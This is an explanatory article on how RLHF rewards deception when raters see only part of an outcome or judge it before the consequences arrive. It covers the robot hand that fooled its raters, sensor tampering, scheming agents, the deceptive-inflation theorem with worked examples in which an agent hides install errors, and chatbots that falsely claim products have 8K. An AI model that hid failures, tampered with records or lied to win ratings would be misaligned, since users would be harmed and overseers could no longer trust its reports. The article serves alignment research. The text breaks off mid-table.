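# Feedback from raters who see only part of an outcome, or rate it before its consequences arrive

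## What the rater sees, and what the agent may want

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their behavior instead of a score that a programmer has written in advance. The person judging is called the rater, though sometimes a second AI model does the job. Developers of language models rely heavily on RLHF, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) credits it with a decisive part in steering those models toward human objectives. But raters can judge only what they believe has happened, and the researchers who first scaled RLHF up to modern neural networks ran into that limit during their work.

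In June 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind announced an algorithm that learned tasks from people's choices between two short video clips of its behavior. One task called for a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the hand instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to raters to be grasping it. The team reported fixing the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. The technical paper published the same month does not mention the hand.

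### From comparisons to a policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop of three processes that run side by side. A policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, acts in the environment and produces recordings. A person compares pairs of clips from them, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the researchers discard the pair. The researchers fit a second neural network, the reward model, to these choices. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize the reward that the reward model predicts, which produces new recordings for the person to compare.

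The fitting step works like chess ratings. The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number, and the numbers add up to a total for the clip. If two clips have totals A and B, the model's predicted chance that a person prefers the clip with total A is

e^A / (e^A + e^B).

A rater has a 50% chance of preferring either clip if their totals are equal, and about a 73% chance of preferring the higher one if the totals are 2 and 1. Fitting means searching for the numbers that make people's choices as likely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random one time in ten, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

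Training uses a reward model because a policy may need thousands of hours of practice, and nobody can watch all of it. To teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a person compared about 900 pairs of clips in under an hour, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience. The reward model scored everything the person didn't see. Chatbot training follows roughly the same loop, except that the person compares two written answers instead of two clips.

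Two different errors can occur. The first is that the reward model mispredicts the raters. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. On the video game Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical volleys. They addressed this by continuing to collect comparisons as the policy changed. The second error is that the raters misjudge the outcome, as they did with the robot hand. The reward model predicted their judgments correctly, so more comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake.

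In their written instructions, Christiano and colleagues deliberately limited the 2017 raters to judging events they saw in the clip. If a game character had died just before the clip began, the raters were to treat its play as average. If a simulated pendulum had swung out of the frame, they were to prefer a clip that showed one still upright. The standard versions of the robot tasks also penalize large torques, the turning forces in the joints. Christiano and colleagues dropped that penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque, which also means the raters could hardly have taught a robot to limit it.

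### Three gaps between the rating and the outcome

The robot hand exploited something that the rater could not see. This problem is called partial observability, because the rater observes some of what happened but not the full state of the world. Scott Emmons, who co-authored a mathematical treatment of the problem, gives an everyday example in Filan's podcast interview *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024). A child whose parents have told him to clean the house, but who would rather play, sweeps the dirt under the couch. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, the post on that treatment, traces the robot hand's behavior to the same cause, a rater who watches from one angle. The treatment names two ways in which training can go wrong as a result: deceptive inflation, where the agent makes its work look better than it is, and overjustification, where it wastes effort on showing the rater work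 that was already good.

A rater can also observe everything that has happened and still rate an outcome before its consequences arrive. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), imagines a model that makes a company's supply chain more efficient from day to day but less able to withstand a rare shortage. A rater who judges the model before a shortage will rate it highly. More monitoring would not help, because the shortage has not happened yet. The rater would have to forecast its effects or wait.

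In the remaining case, sensor tampering, the agent changes what the rater's instruments show without bringing about the outcome they are meant to measure. In an earlier guest post for Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, Cotra (2021) warned that models seeking approval might learn to edit the cameras and sensors people use to follow events. The best-known thought experiment of this kind is the SmartVault, whose cameras can keep showing a diamond that is no longer there.

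By the letter of the definition, the robot hand tampered, because it changed what the camera showed without grasping anything. But it did not alter the camera, which accurately recorded the view from its position, and a second camera at the side would have exposed the trick. An agent that can rewrite the video feed can rewrite the second feed as well, so the term "tampering" is most useful when reserved for agents that act on the instrument or its record.

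One incident can involve several of these gaps. When a chemical leaks behind a wall, the rater doesn't see the leak start, and people fall ill only after the rating is given. If the agent also silences the alarm, it is tampering.

### Three goals an agent might have

Suppose training produces an agent with a goal in the sense used in *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), meaning that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. This doesn't imply that the agent has feelings. Three goals matter most for ratings. A reward agent aims at the recorded reward signal, the number that the training process uses. An approval agent aims at the rater's judgment that its work is good. An intended-value agent aims at the outcome that the rater meant the rating to track. In the case of the hand, the reward agent aims at a number in a log, the approval agent at the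 belief of a rater watching a screen, and the intended-value agent at the hand actually grasping the object.

An earlier version of this distinction appears in Cotra's 2021 post, which compared AI training to an eight-year-old heir hiring an adult to run a trillion-dollar company. The child can judge candidates only by how they perform in a trial. Saints want to look after the child's interests, Sycophants do whatever pleases the child in the short run, and Schemers have plans of their own and behave well until they have the job. The Saint is the intended-value agent. The Sycophant covers the other two agents, which Cotra's 2022 essay began to distinguish. She noted that "maximizing reward" might mean caring about the number stored in a data center, about certain people entering a positive number, or about certain people believing that the work is going well.

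Carlsmith's scheme has four classes of agent. His "reward-on-the-episode seekers" value some component of the reward process for its own sake, within the period over which training exerts pressure. His "training saints" pursue the goal that the reward process specifies, which is roughly the goal whose pursuit would earn reward across many variations of the situation with the reward process held fixed. They are easy to mistake for the intended-value agent, but if the process includes a badly placed camera, their goal may be only to appear to grasp an object. A training saint can therefore pursue what earns a high rating without caring what the rater wanted. The other two classes are schemers and agents with some unintended goal that happened to do well in training.

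Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) divides the reward agent into three kinds: one that wants high reward for the whole episode, one that wants only the reinforcement attached to its current action, and one that wants to be the model its developers deploy, even if that means less reward. The first two behave identically when developers give a single reward at the end of an episode, as they usually do with language models. "Reward agent" here means the first kind unless the difference matters.

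Schemers are missing from the trio, though they may be more dangerous. Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that a goal-directed model that understands its own situation well, is somewhat better than human and was trained by standard methods would perform well in training partly to gain power later. But a schemer under observation does whatever scores well, so in most rated cases it behaves like a reward agent. Real systems will probably have mixed motives, as both Carlsmith and Redwood Research allow, but the pure types are useful because each leads to a definite prediction.

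### Approval now, approval later, approval on full information

"The rater approves" can mean three things, and an approval agent's behavior depends heavily on which of them it is after.

Approval in the moment is the rater's judgment at the time of rating, based on whatever they can see then. The 2017 loop collected this kind of approval, from contractors who spent three to five seconds on an average comparison. Approval after later discovery is the same person's judgment once consequences have appeared or someone has checked. Developers can use it in training by reviewing old episodes and replacing good scores with bad ones. Cotra doubted that this would reliably teach honesty. An agent that is penalized whenever people find a harm can avoid penalties either by not causing harm or by hiding it better. Which of these it learns should depend on how often people discover harms, and developers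 do not see the ones that stay hidden.

Approval on full information is the judgment the rater would make after seeing everything relevant, including the agent's reasons and the eventual effects. Nobody collects it, because no rater ever has all that information. It comes closest to intended value, but the two can still differ, since a fully informed rater may weigh the facts badly or refuse to believe them. In Cotra's example, the Catholic Church trains an AI in the 1400s, and the AI discovers that the Earth goes round the Sun. The AI would get more reward by keeping quiet about this, even if its raters could observe more.

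### When a rating can tell the agents apart

If the rating followed the outcome perfectly in every situation the agent could reach, the three goals would lead to the same actions, because the best outcome would also get the most approval and the highest score. A developer could run the training for years, see only excellent behavior, and have no evidence about which of the three goals the agent had.

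When what raters see differs from what happened, the goals can favor different actions. Suppose a robot hand succeeds in six out of ten attempts to grasp an object. Raters watching through one camera recognize failed grasps, but when the hand only hovers near the object, they mistake this for a grasp nine times in ten. Suppose also that the agent can write to the file where the scores are kept. The numbers are invented, and each is an average per attempt.

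| What the hand does | Object actually held | Rater believes it held | Score on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to grasp | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hovers before the camera | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Stays still and overwrites the score | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each agent chooses the action with the highest value in its own column. The intended-value agent tries to grasp, the agent that wants approval in the moment hovers, and the reward agent overwrites the file. If cameras cover every side and the file is locked, hovering scores zero in all three columns, overwriting is impossible, and all three agents try to grasp.

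With a single camera and the file locked, the intended-value agent would behave differently from the other two, which would behave alike because the score copies the rater's belief. Those two would differ only if they had access to the record. Late consequences can also make approval agents differ from one another. If a hard squeeze holds the object securely but leaves a crack that shows the next day, an agent that wants approval today squeezes hard, while one that wants approval after discovery is gentler, provided it expects somebody to look.

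Agents with different goals may still behave the same when there is a gap between what the rater sees and what happened. An agent that has never discovered hovering will keep trying to grasp the object, whatever its goal. So will a reward agent that expects an audit with a heavy penalty. Good behavior in the presence of a gap is therefore weaker evidence of a good goal than it looks.

### What the feedback rewards, and what the agent ends up wanting

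The robot hand hovered because raters preferred clips in which it hovered. Nothing OpenAI reported suggests that the network controlling the hand represented raters at all, let alone wanted to fool them. Trial and error was enough to produce the behavior. Presumably some early movement drifted across the camera's line of sight, a person preferred that clip, and training made such movements more common.

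The question of which behavior the feedback rewards is separate from the question of which goal, if any, the trained agent ends up with. Anyone who knows what the raters see and how they form beliefs can in principle work out which behavior is rewarded without looking inside the agent. Emmons says in the interview that he and his co-authors sought a definition of deception that was "agnostic to the agent's internal mental processes". The ratings alone are not enough to determine which goal, if any, the agent has.

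Cotra's 2021 post gives a small example of how training examples can leave open what a network learns. A neural network learns the word "thneeb" from objects that are all red and all the same shape. It then has to choose between a red object of another shape and an object of the same shape in another color. Most people choose by shape, but networks usually choose by color, which fits the training examples equally well. The choice depends on a bias in the learner, and when the learner is acquiring goals, nobody knows that bias in advance.

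The main dispute is how far that bias can be trusted. Optimists, as Cotra reports them, expect the simplest agent that performs well to be roughly the one the developers intended. Cotra thinks the feedback works against this. In her 2022 essay, she argues that training would push a capable model to "play the training game", which means making its behavior look as desirable as possible while knowingly disregarding what people intended wherever the two conflict. If training rewards deceit in even a few situations, straightforward honesty gets less reward than gaming, and otherwise it only ties. An optimist could reply that a learner's bias can outweigh a small or rare difference in reward, which may sometimes be true. Much then depends on how large and frequent the differences are, and that depends on the gaps in what raters see.

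Her argument also applies to agents that mean well. A model that wanted to help people and understood its situation would have had to play the same game to keep that goal through training. It would then have behaved exactly like a model playing the game with a quite different goal.

Observing a model's behavior can narrow down what it wants but can't settle the question. Redwood Research, which sees signs of something like reward-seeking in some current models, suggests that developers keep a high-quality check out of training and use it only for evaluation. If a model scores well with its ordinary raters and badly on the check, it has been exploiting the raters, though a schemer that had to exploit them to survive training would show the same pattern. The "honest test" is more direct. Developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training process inside an isolated system and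 see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward agent should accept if it believes the offer. If developers then train the model not to accept, it may only learn to disbelieve later offers.

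## Calculating what partial feedback rewards

*When Your AIs Deceive You*, a 2024 paper by Leon Lang, Scott Emmons and four colleagues at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, shows how to calculate which behavior a set of ratings rewards.

### From events to ratings

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including parts nobody is watching. The agent sees the state and chooses an action, and the world moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. After a fixed number of steps the episode ends, leaving a sequence of states, s. Each state has a reward, which represents how much the rater would value it if they knew about it, and the true return G(s) is the sum of the rewards along the sequence. The true value of a policy π, written J(π), is the average of G over the sequences the policy produces, weighted by how often it produces each one.

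If raters saw whole sequences, their comparisons would be enough to find the best policy. Lang and colleagues use the same chess-style formula as the 2017 loop, which can also be used to infer differences in value from how often a rater prefers one sequence to another. A rater who prefers one sequence 73% of the time must value it about 1 point higher. A learner with unlimited comparisons can therefore recover every return, up to a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

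Now suppose the rater sees only an observation of each state, such as a line in a log, and several states may produce the same observation. The rater has to judge what happened from the sequence of observations, o. Lang and colleagues represent that judgment as a belief B(s | o), the probability the rater gives to the sequence of states s after seeing o. These beliefs form a matrix B, with one row for each possible observation sequence and one column for each possible state sequence. Each row adds up to 1. The main result doesn't require the beliefs to be sensible.

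The rater turns each row into a value by averaging. If a blank log leaves them thinking that a return of 1 and a return of −5 are equally likely, the blank log is worth −2 to them. They compare logs with the same chess-style formula, but put these expected returns where a fully informed rater would put the true ones. This gives every sequence an observed return:

G_obs(s) = the sum, over all sequences s′, of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′),

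where O(s) is what the rater sees when s happens. In the example, G_obs is −2 whether the true return was 1 or −5, because the rater saw the same blank log both times.

The learning algorithm treats each comparison as a judgment of whole sequences, even though the rater saw only part of the outcome, so it infers G_obs instead of G from the preference rates. By the rater's formula, the log odds of preferring s to s′ are proportional to G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′). Holding s′ fixed and varying s therefore gives G_obs for every sequence, up to a constant. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy π that maximizes J_obs(π), the average G_obs. J_obs weights each return by the average probability the rater gives it, whereas J weights each return by how often it happens.

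Dropping the reward model doesn't help. Lang and colleagues point out that direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the policy directly on the comparisons, has the same target when the comparisons come from partial observations.

### Two errors and two failures

A rater who sees only part of what happened can rate it too high or too low. For a single sequence, the overestimation error E+ and the underestimation error E− are

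E+(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E−(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

For any single sequence, at least one of them is zero. Averaged over the sequences a policy produces, both can be positive, since the policy may look better than it was in one sequence and worse in another. In the simplest case, an answer is either right (worth 1) or wrong (worth 0), and the rater is always certain which it is. A policy's E+ is then how often it gives a wrong answer that the rater accepts, and its E− is how often it gives a right answer that the rater rejects.

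Both failures are defined by comparing a policy π with a reference policy. Lang and colleagues use the truly best policy, the one with the highest J, as the reference.

- *Deceptive inflation*: π has a higher E+ than the reference and a higher J_obs.
- *Overjustification*: π has a lower E− than the reference and a lower J.

Deceptive inflation follows a plain-English definition by Peter Park and colleagues, who describe deception as systematically causing false beliefs while pursuing something other than the truth. Here the higher E+ corresponds to the false beliefs, and the higher J_obs to the other goal.

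Overjustification is a less familiar failure. Correcting a rater who underestimates your work can be useful, and it becomes a failure only when it does more harm than good. In an example from Lang and colleagues, a PhD student meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time on next steps. If the student instead spends the full hour detailing last week's work, the advisor is better informed but the project is worse off.

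In his interview with Filan, Emmons accepted that overjustification is partly a loss that comes with caution. Raters who rightly suspect hidden misbehavior will reward agents for proving their innocence, and the proof takes time or lowers quality. He also found it hopeful that the same training that rewards hiding failures rewards revealing successes.

Whether an agent counts as deceptive depends on the reference policy it is compared with. Emmons described a thought experiment in which an agent that does nothing leaves its user ignorant of the names on page 79 of a phone book, while an agent that reads the book aloud does not. It would be odd to call the idle agent deceptive for that reason. Measuring only beliefs about the return avoids this problem, because the reward doesn't depend on those names. Using the best policy as the reference rules out comparison with an agent that keeps informing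 the user and never finishes the task. Emmons and his co-authors considered letting readers choose any reference policy, but decided that this made it too easy to get a misleading answer.

### Why at least one of them must occur

The paper's central result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that the rater's observations are deterministic, meaning that the same events always produce the same observations. Suppose one policy is best by J_obs but not by J, and another is best by J but not by J_obs. The first must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second.

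The proof rests on one identity. For any sequence, E+ − E− equals G_obs − G: if the rater overestimates, E+ is the whole difference and E− is zero, and if the rater underestimates, it is the other way round. Averaging over a policy's sequences gives

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E+(π) − E−(π).

Call the policy that looks best π and the truly best one π*. Since π* isn't best by J_obs, π has the higher J_obs. Since π isn't best by J, it has the lower J. (In its last step, the paper's appendix prints the inequality for J the wrong way round.) So the gain in appearance, J_obs(π) − J_obs(π*), and the loss in reality, J(π*) − J(π), are both positive, and so is their sum. Rearranging the sum and applying the identity to each policy gives

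[E+(π) − E+(π*)] + [E−(π*) − E−(π)] = gain in appearance + loss in reality > 0.

The two brackets have a positive sum, so at least one of them is positive. If the first is positive, π has a higher E+ as well as a higher J_obs, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, π has a lower E− as well as a lower J, which is overjustification.

The equation also limits the loss in reality, which can't exceed the sum of the two brackets. That sum can't exceed E+(π) + E−(π*). So if raters overestimate the trained policy only slightly, and would underestimate the best policy only slightly, the loss from training on their feedback is small. Underestimating good work the agent never does counts as much toward this limit as overestimating the work it does.

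The argument uses optimality only to guarantee that one policy looks better than another while being worse, and the appendix proves the same conclusion for any two policies related in that way. So if a training step raises J_obs and lowers J, the new policy has one of the two failures relative to the old one, even if training stops long before reaching an optimum. Emmons made a similar point about RLHF, telling Filan that, as far as he could see, the tension would arise in any process that maximizes how good people believe the world to be.

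### Example A: hiding the error message

An agent has to install software on a user's computer, and the rater reads only the log. The agent first installs the graphics-card drivers, which always succeeds and leaves a success message. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running programs on the graphics card. The CUDA installation succeeds with probability p. If it fails, an error message appears in the log unless the agent added 2>/dev/null to its command, which discards error messages. If it succeeds, a success message appears either way.

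Installing the drivers is worth 1 point, and a working CUDA installation is worth 10. A failed attempt loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses a further r, because the user would rather know about it. After a hidden failure, the log contains only the message about the drivers, as it would if the agent had stopped after installing them. A rater who sees this log assigns probability p_H to a hidden failure and 1 − p_H to the agent never having tried to install CUDA.

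With p = 0.5, r = 1 and p_H = 0.5, a log that shows only the drivers could come from an honest stop, worth 1, or a hidden failure, worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5, and the rater values it at −2. An admitted failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4 and a success is worth 11, and the rater values both correctly. Each attempt succeeds half the time, so the policies compare as follows.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | J | J_obs | E+ | E− |
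|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Policies that skip the drivers do worse by both measures. Logging errors has the highest true reward, (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5. Hiding them has a true reward of (11 − 5)/2 = 3.0, but it looks to the rater like (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, so training selects it. Its E+ is 1.5, compared with 0 for honest logging, which makes it deceptive inflation. As the equation requires, this 1.5 increase equals the 1.0 gain in apparent reward plus the 0.5 loss in true reward.

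The agent's choice depends only on what the rater makes of a failure. Hiding pays when a log that shows only the drivers is worth more to the rater than an admitted failure:

1 − p_H(5 + r) > −4, that is, p_H < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. A rater who thinks it 80% likely that such a log conceals a failure still rewards concealment, because they weigh a 20% chance of success against the certain failure in a log that admits one. The installation's probability of success doesn't affect the threshold, since hiding changes nothing when the installation works. Raising r makes hidden failures worse and lowers the threshold, to one half at r = 5. When r is zero, hiding does no harm by the rater's own values, and the rater rewards it unless certain that something was hidden.

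So with p = 0.5, a suspicious enough rater gets the right behavior. Suspicion can't achieve this if CUDA rarely installs successfully. When p is below 1/3, the attempt isn't worth the risk, and the best policy is to stop after the drivers. But training never selects stopping, whatever the rater believes, because trying and hiding failures always looks better than stopping, by p × (10 + p_H(5 + r)) points. If the attempt fails, the rater sees the same log as if the agent had stopped, and if it succeeds, the agent gets the credit.

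What the agent does instead depends on how suspicious the rater is. Let p = 0.1, keeping r = 1. A rater with p_H = 0.5 rewards trying the installation and hiding any failure, which has a J of −3.4, compared with 1 for stopping. A more suspicious rater, with p_H = 0.9, values the driver-only log at −4.4, so the agent does better by trying openly, with J and J_obs both at −2.5. It attempts an installation that will probably fail, and logs any failure, to avoid being suspected of failing in secret. This is overjustification because E− falls from 5.4 for the honest stop to zero while the user loses 3.5 points.

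### Example B: proving a success that nobody doubted enough to ask about

In the second example, the agent installs Python and may then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installer reports only errors, so a successful install leaves no trace in the log. A verbose option prints a long confirmation, which the rater finds tiresome and which lowers the reward by r. The formulas in the paper imply rewards of 5 for a quiet success, −1 for a failure, and 5 − r for a verbose success, counting only what happens after Python is installed. A log that mentions only Python could mean either a quiet success or no attempt, and the rater assigns probability p_D to the success.

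Again let p = 0.5 and r = 1, and compare a distrustful rater, who puts the chance of a quiet success at 0.1, with a trusting one, who puts it at 0.9.

| After installing Python, the agent | J | J_obs, distrustful rater | J_obs, trusting rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| installs NumPy quietly | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| installs NumPy verbosely | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The quiet installation is the best policy, but neither rater's feedback leads the agent to choose it. With the distrustful rater, the agent switches on verbose logging to prove that it did the work, which lowers the true value by half a point. With the trusting rater, it skips the work, because a Python-only log already earns 90% of the credit for a success and attempting the installation risks a visible error.

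The switch comes where the two look equally good. Stopping looks worth 5p_D, and verbose installation is worth p(5 − r) − (1 − p), or p(6 − r) − 1, so skipping pays when

p_D > (p(6 − r) − 1)/5,

which is 0.3 with these numbers. Quiet installation never wins on either side of the threshold. It produces the same log as stopping when it succeeds and a worse one when it fails, so stopping always looks better.

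Lang and colleagues describe the trusting rater's agent skipping NumPy as deceptive inflation, and their tabulated results also mark it as overjustification. It meets the definition of overjustification because its E− and J are both lower than the best policy's. Its E− is lower because an agent that never does quiet good work can't have that work underestimated. Overjustification therefore includes some behavior that reveals nothing, so the label alone isn't evidence that the rater learned anything.

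The appendix has smaller examples that go further. In one, the best outcome looks identical to a disastrous one, so the trained agent avoids it and settles for a second-rate outcome that is somewhat better than it looks. This leaves the user worse off even though the rater doesn't overestimate anything. In another, chance decides whether an episode begins in a good or a bad state, and the rater can't tell which. An agent that starts in the bad state passes up an extra reward because collecting it would reveal the bad start. If the good and bad starts are swapped, the agent accepts a loss to show that it started well.

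### How the simulations compared

Lang and colleagues also simulated the two examples on a computer. A simulated rater, following the chess-style formula exactly, compared every pair of possible episodes. They fitted a reward model to the rater's preference rates, with one number for each state, and computed the policy that maximizes it. They repeated the training ten times in each of four settings, and each setting gave the same policy every time. With a half-suspicious rater, the agent hid its errors. With a very suspicious rater and a 10% chance of success, it tried CUDA openly. The agent installed NumPy verbosely for the distrustful rater and skipped the installation for the trusting one.

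They then fixed p at 0.5 and varied the penalty r and the rater's belief. In Example A, the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula 5/(5 + r) predicts. In Example B, the formula's predictions were correct in all but four cases. In those four, it predicted that the agent would skip NumPy, but the agent logged verbosely instead.

The reward model may explain these exceptions, because in Example B no list with one number per state can reproduce G_obs. Under G_obs, a logged NumPy failure is 1 point worse than stopping if Python was never installed, but 1 + 5p_D points worse if Python is in place, because only then does stopping look like a possible success. A list with one number for failure and one for stopping must have the same difference in both situations. Any compromise makes stopping after Python look less attractive than it does under G_obs, which favors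 verbose logging, as happened in all four cases. Example A has no such conflict.

These runs confirm the algebra and show that the standard fitting procedure gets close to the J_obs-optimal policy in problems with a handful of states. They involve no people and no language model. They can't show how suspicious real raters are, because the researchers chose the rater's beliefs.

### What the result assumes

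The claim that RLHF maximizes J_obs requires deterministic observations, although the identity J_obs − J = E+ − E− holds even if the rater's view is noisy. Suppose noise makes one episode look equal to another half the time and 4 points better the other half. The rater prefers it 50% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second, or 74% overall. Working backward from 74% gives a difference of about 1, but the average difference was 2. So with noise, the learner ends up with something that is neither G nor G_obs. Deterministic observations can still be uninformative, like the driver-only log in Example A.

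The rater's belief is also fixed. It depends on what the rater sees and doesn't change with the policy, which causes the gap between J_obs and J. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs(π) = J(π) if the rater knows the agent's policy π exactly, knows how the environment works and reasons perfectly. Such a rater sometimes overrates an episode and sometimes underrates one, but the errors cancel out because the average of correct conditional expectations is the overall expectation. A rater who knew the policy could give a correct average rating without looking at any episode.

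In Example A, a rater who knows that the agent always tries and hides its failures will read a driver-only log as a certain failure and value it at −5. The rater therefore values hiding at (11 − 5)/2 = 3.0, which is its true value. A rater who knows that the agent always stops will give the same log its true value of 1. Raters need this knowledge about every policy that training compares, because the same log has to be read differently for each. A rater whose beliefs are correct only for the current agent can still reward a departure from it. If the agent has always stopped after the drivers, the rater has no reason to suspect a hidden failure and will rate the first one as highly as an honest stop.

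Lang and colleagues call the condition unrealistic. Filan described the difficulty to Emmons as circular. A rater who thinks deception likely gets an agent that overjustifies, and one who thinks it unlikely gets an agent that deceives, so the rater needs a belief that produces an agent matching it. Emmons said that he and his co-authors had considered treating the belief as a strategic choice, picked for the behavior it would produce. In Example A with p = 0.5 this would work, because a rater who suspects more than 83% of driver-only logs gets an agent that never produces one. When success is unlikely, no fixed belief works.

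Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't compute expected returns or choose by the chess-style formula. They call their rater an optimistic assumption, since real raters should cause problems at least as bad. They also give a small example in which the agent goes wrong however the rater chooses. The agent can aim for outcome a, b or c. People want c, but b looks the same to the rater, and aiming for c sometimes lands on a by accident. Feedback can't separate b from c. If it favors them over a, the agent aims for b, because aiming for b never ends in a. If it favors a, the agent aims for a.

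They concede a more serious limit, which is that nobody in a complex environment assigns a probability to every possible course of events. People have beliefs about a few features that matter to them, such as whether the program works, and a practical version of the model would have to start from those beliefs.

The model also leaves out whatever the agent tells the rater, because observations depend on the state of the world and not directly on the agent's actions. It doesn't cover, for example, an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the investments are growing. A later paper, *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), keeps J and J_obs, calls the difference between them the evaluation error, and defines the observation as a function of the agent's actions as well as the states. Its rater sees only part of an episode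 because they lack the time and capacity to review all of it. The identity still holds, because it requires only a true return and an observed return for each episode.

### Whether toy examples count

Lang and colleagues kept their examples simple on purpose, to isolate the factor that leads to deception. With a handful of states, a log a few lines long and a rater who weighs only two explanations for a missing CUDA message, the examples don't look much like the settings where assistants are deployed. But Lang and colleagues expect that factor to occur in practice inside larger systems, where a log may run to thousands of lines. A rater who skims such a log is in much the same position as one who receives a short log with the error removed.

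The theorem places no limit on the number of states, which is a fair answer to the objection that the failures are an artifact of small problems. The theorem doesn't show how often they occur. That depends on how suspicious real raters are of a missing message, how much a hidden failure harms the user, and whether the agent ever happens to discover the trick, all of which the examples assume. Emmons told Filan that measuring how common the failures are in practice was basic empirical work still to be done.

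He also expected the conditions for them to become more common. Someone who asks a chatbot a factual question sees the entire exchange and can check the answer. Someone whose assistant browses the web may see which pages it visited but not what was on them, and a user who can't program won't read the code it wrote. In such cases, the assistant by default sees more than the person rating it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* notes that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

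## Rating before the consequences arrive

The rater in the software example lacked only the full log, but someone rating advice has to predict its consequences. Much of the information they use to do so may come from the system they are rating.

A foresight rating rests on the rater's forecast of the consequences. A hindsight rating comes after the rater has seen the consequences, real or simulated. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value that each kind of rating measures. These definitions explain why an AI system can raise a foresight rating with words alone.

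### How words change a forecast

Let s be the state of the world when a conversation ends, including facts the user doesn't know, and let z be the user's state of mind at that moment. U(s, z) is the benefit the user can expect from acting on z in a world where s is true. Then

foresight value = the sum, over all states s, of b(s | z) × U(s, z)

hindsight value = the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × U(s, z).

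Here b(s | z) is the probability the user gives to s after the conversation, and P(s) is the probability a world model gives to it. A world model is a system that predicts how things will turn out. Liang and colleagues use a language model for this.

The chatbot's words change z. In the foresight value, z affects both what the user does and how likely the user thinks each state is. A chatbot can therefore raise this value by giving better advice or by making good states seem more likely than they are. In the hindsight value, z affects only what the user does, provided the world model's probabilities don't depend on the conversation. A developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. Exaggeration then raises the hindsight value only if it leads the user to a better choice. The foresight value resembles G_obs, except that the rater is also uncertain about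 what happens after the rating.

In one example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture, but none of the three on offer has it. The customer scores 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a television that fails the requirement. A purchase that meets the requirement scores the lowest price among the qualifying options divided by the price paid, so the cheapest qualifying television scores 1. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the televisions had 8K. If the customer believes this with a probability of 0.9 and buys the cheaper of the two, the score is −1.

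| The chatbot's answer | The customer | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of them has 8K | buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Two of them have 8K | buys the cheaper one | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | −1 |

The false answer gets a higher immediate rating but leaves the customer worse off. A customer who believes the claim with probability q expects buying to be worth 2q − 1, so the lie persuades anyone who thinks the claim is more likely true than not to buy.

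The problem can remain even when a suitable product is in stock. In another of the paper's conversations, televisions at $1,860 and $1,438 had 8K resolution, and the chatbot's information on a third, at $1,010, didn't specify the resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that the third one had 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended the one at $1,438. Under the scoring rule, each purchase seemed to the customer to be worth 1, but the first was actually worth −1.

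A rater who waits to see consequences still misses the later ones. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much these can matter. Suppose each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, and the rewards at any step differ by at most 1 point. If the rater sees N steps of consequences, later ones can shift the comparison by at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ) points. In ordinary RLHF, N = 0. With γ = 0.9, the limit falls from 9 points at N = 0 to about 0.05 at N = 50. With γ = 0.99, it is still about 60 points at N = 50, out of a possible 100. Raters therefore need to see most of the period over which the consequences matter, which may be years for slow harms.

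### Three simulated advice services

Liang and colleagues tested their method in a simulated online marketplace, restaurant guide and course adviser. Each conversation offered the customer three options in one category, such as laptops or Japanese restaurants, and each option had a price and eight features. The chatbot could read the whole list, but the customer had to ask about it. Some features were unspecified, so the chatbot could either admit it didn't know or make something up.

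The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer, predicted the outcomes and supplied the ratings. For each service, the team collected 10,000 training comparisons. In each, the customer consulted the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy and chose the store whose service it preferred. With immediate feedback, it chose based on the conversation. With "partial hindsight", it first learned whether the item it had bought met its requirement.

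The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the marketplace after training with either direct preference optimization or a reward model and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Satisfaction ranges from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
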